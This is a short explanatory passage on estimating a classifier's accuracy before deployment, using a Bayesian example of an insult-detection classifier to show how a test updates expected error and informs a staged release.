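The impossibility results prove that every method of estimating accuracy before release is badly wrong in some possible future. They don't prove that such futures are common, or that a tester learns nothing from a good test. If estimates made without deployment labels were worthless, Garg and colleagues would have been very unlikely to find average errors of only a few points on most of their datasets.

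A test is informative whenever its result is more probable in one future than in another. Suppose the website's developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the classifier can recognise insults in unfamiliar wording. Its error rate will be 1% if it can and 21% if it can't. The developer generates insults in many new wordings, has people check them, and runs the classifier on them. If the result is nine times as probable for a classifier with this ability as for one without it, the chance that the classifier has the ability rises from 50% to 90%, and the expected error rate falls from 11% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%.

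The developer still can't rule out an error rate of 21%, and further tests won't help if their results are equally probable in both futures. But the calculation helps the developer decide how to release the classifier. If the first stage covers 1,000 comments, the developer should expect about 30 mistakes, or about 210 in the bad future. Releasing the classifier at once to a site with ten million comments a day would risk about 2.1 million mistakes on the first day.
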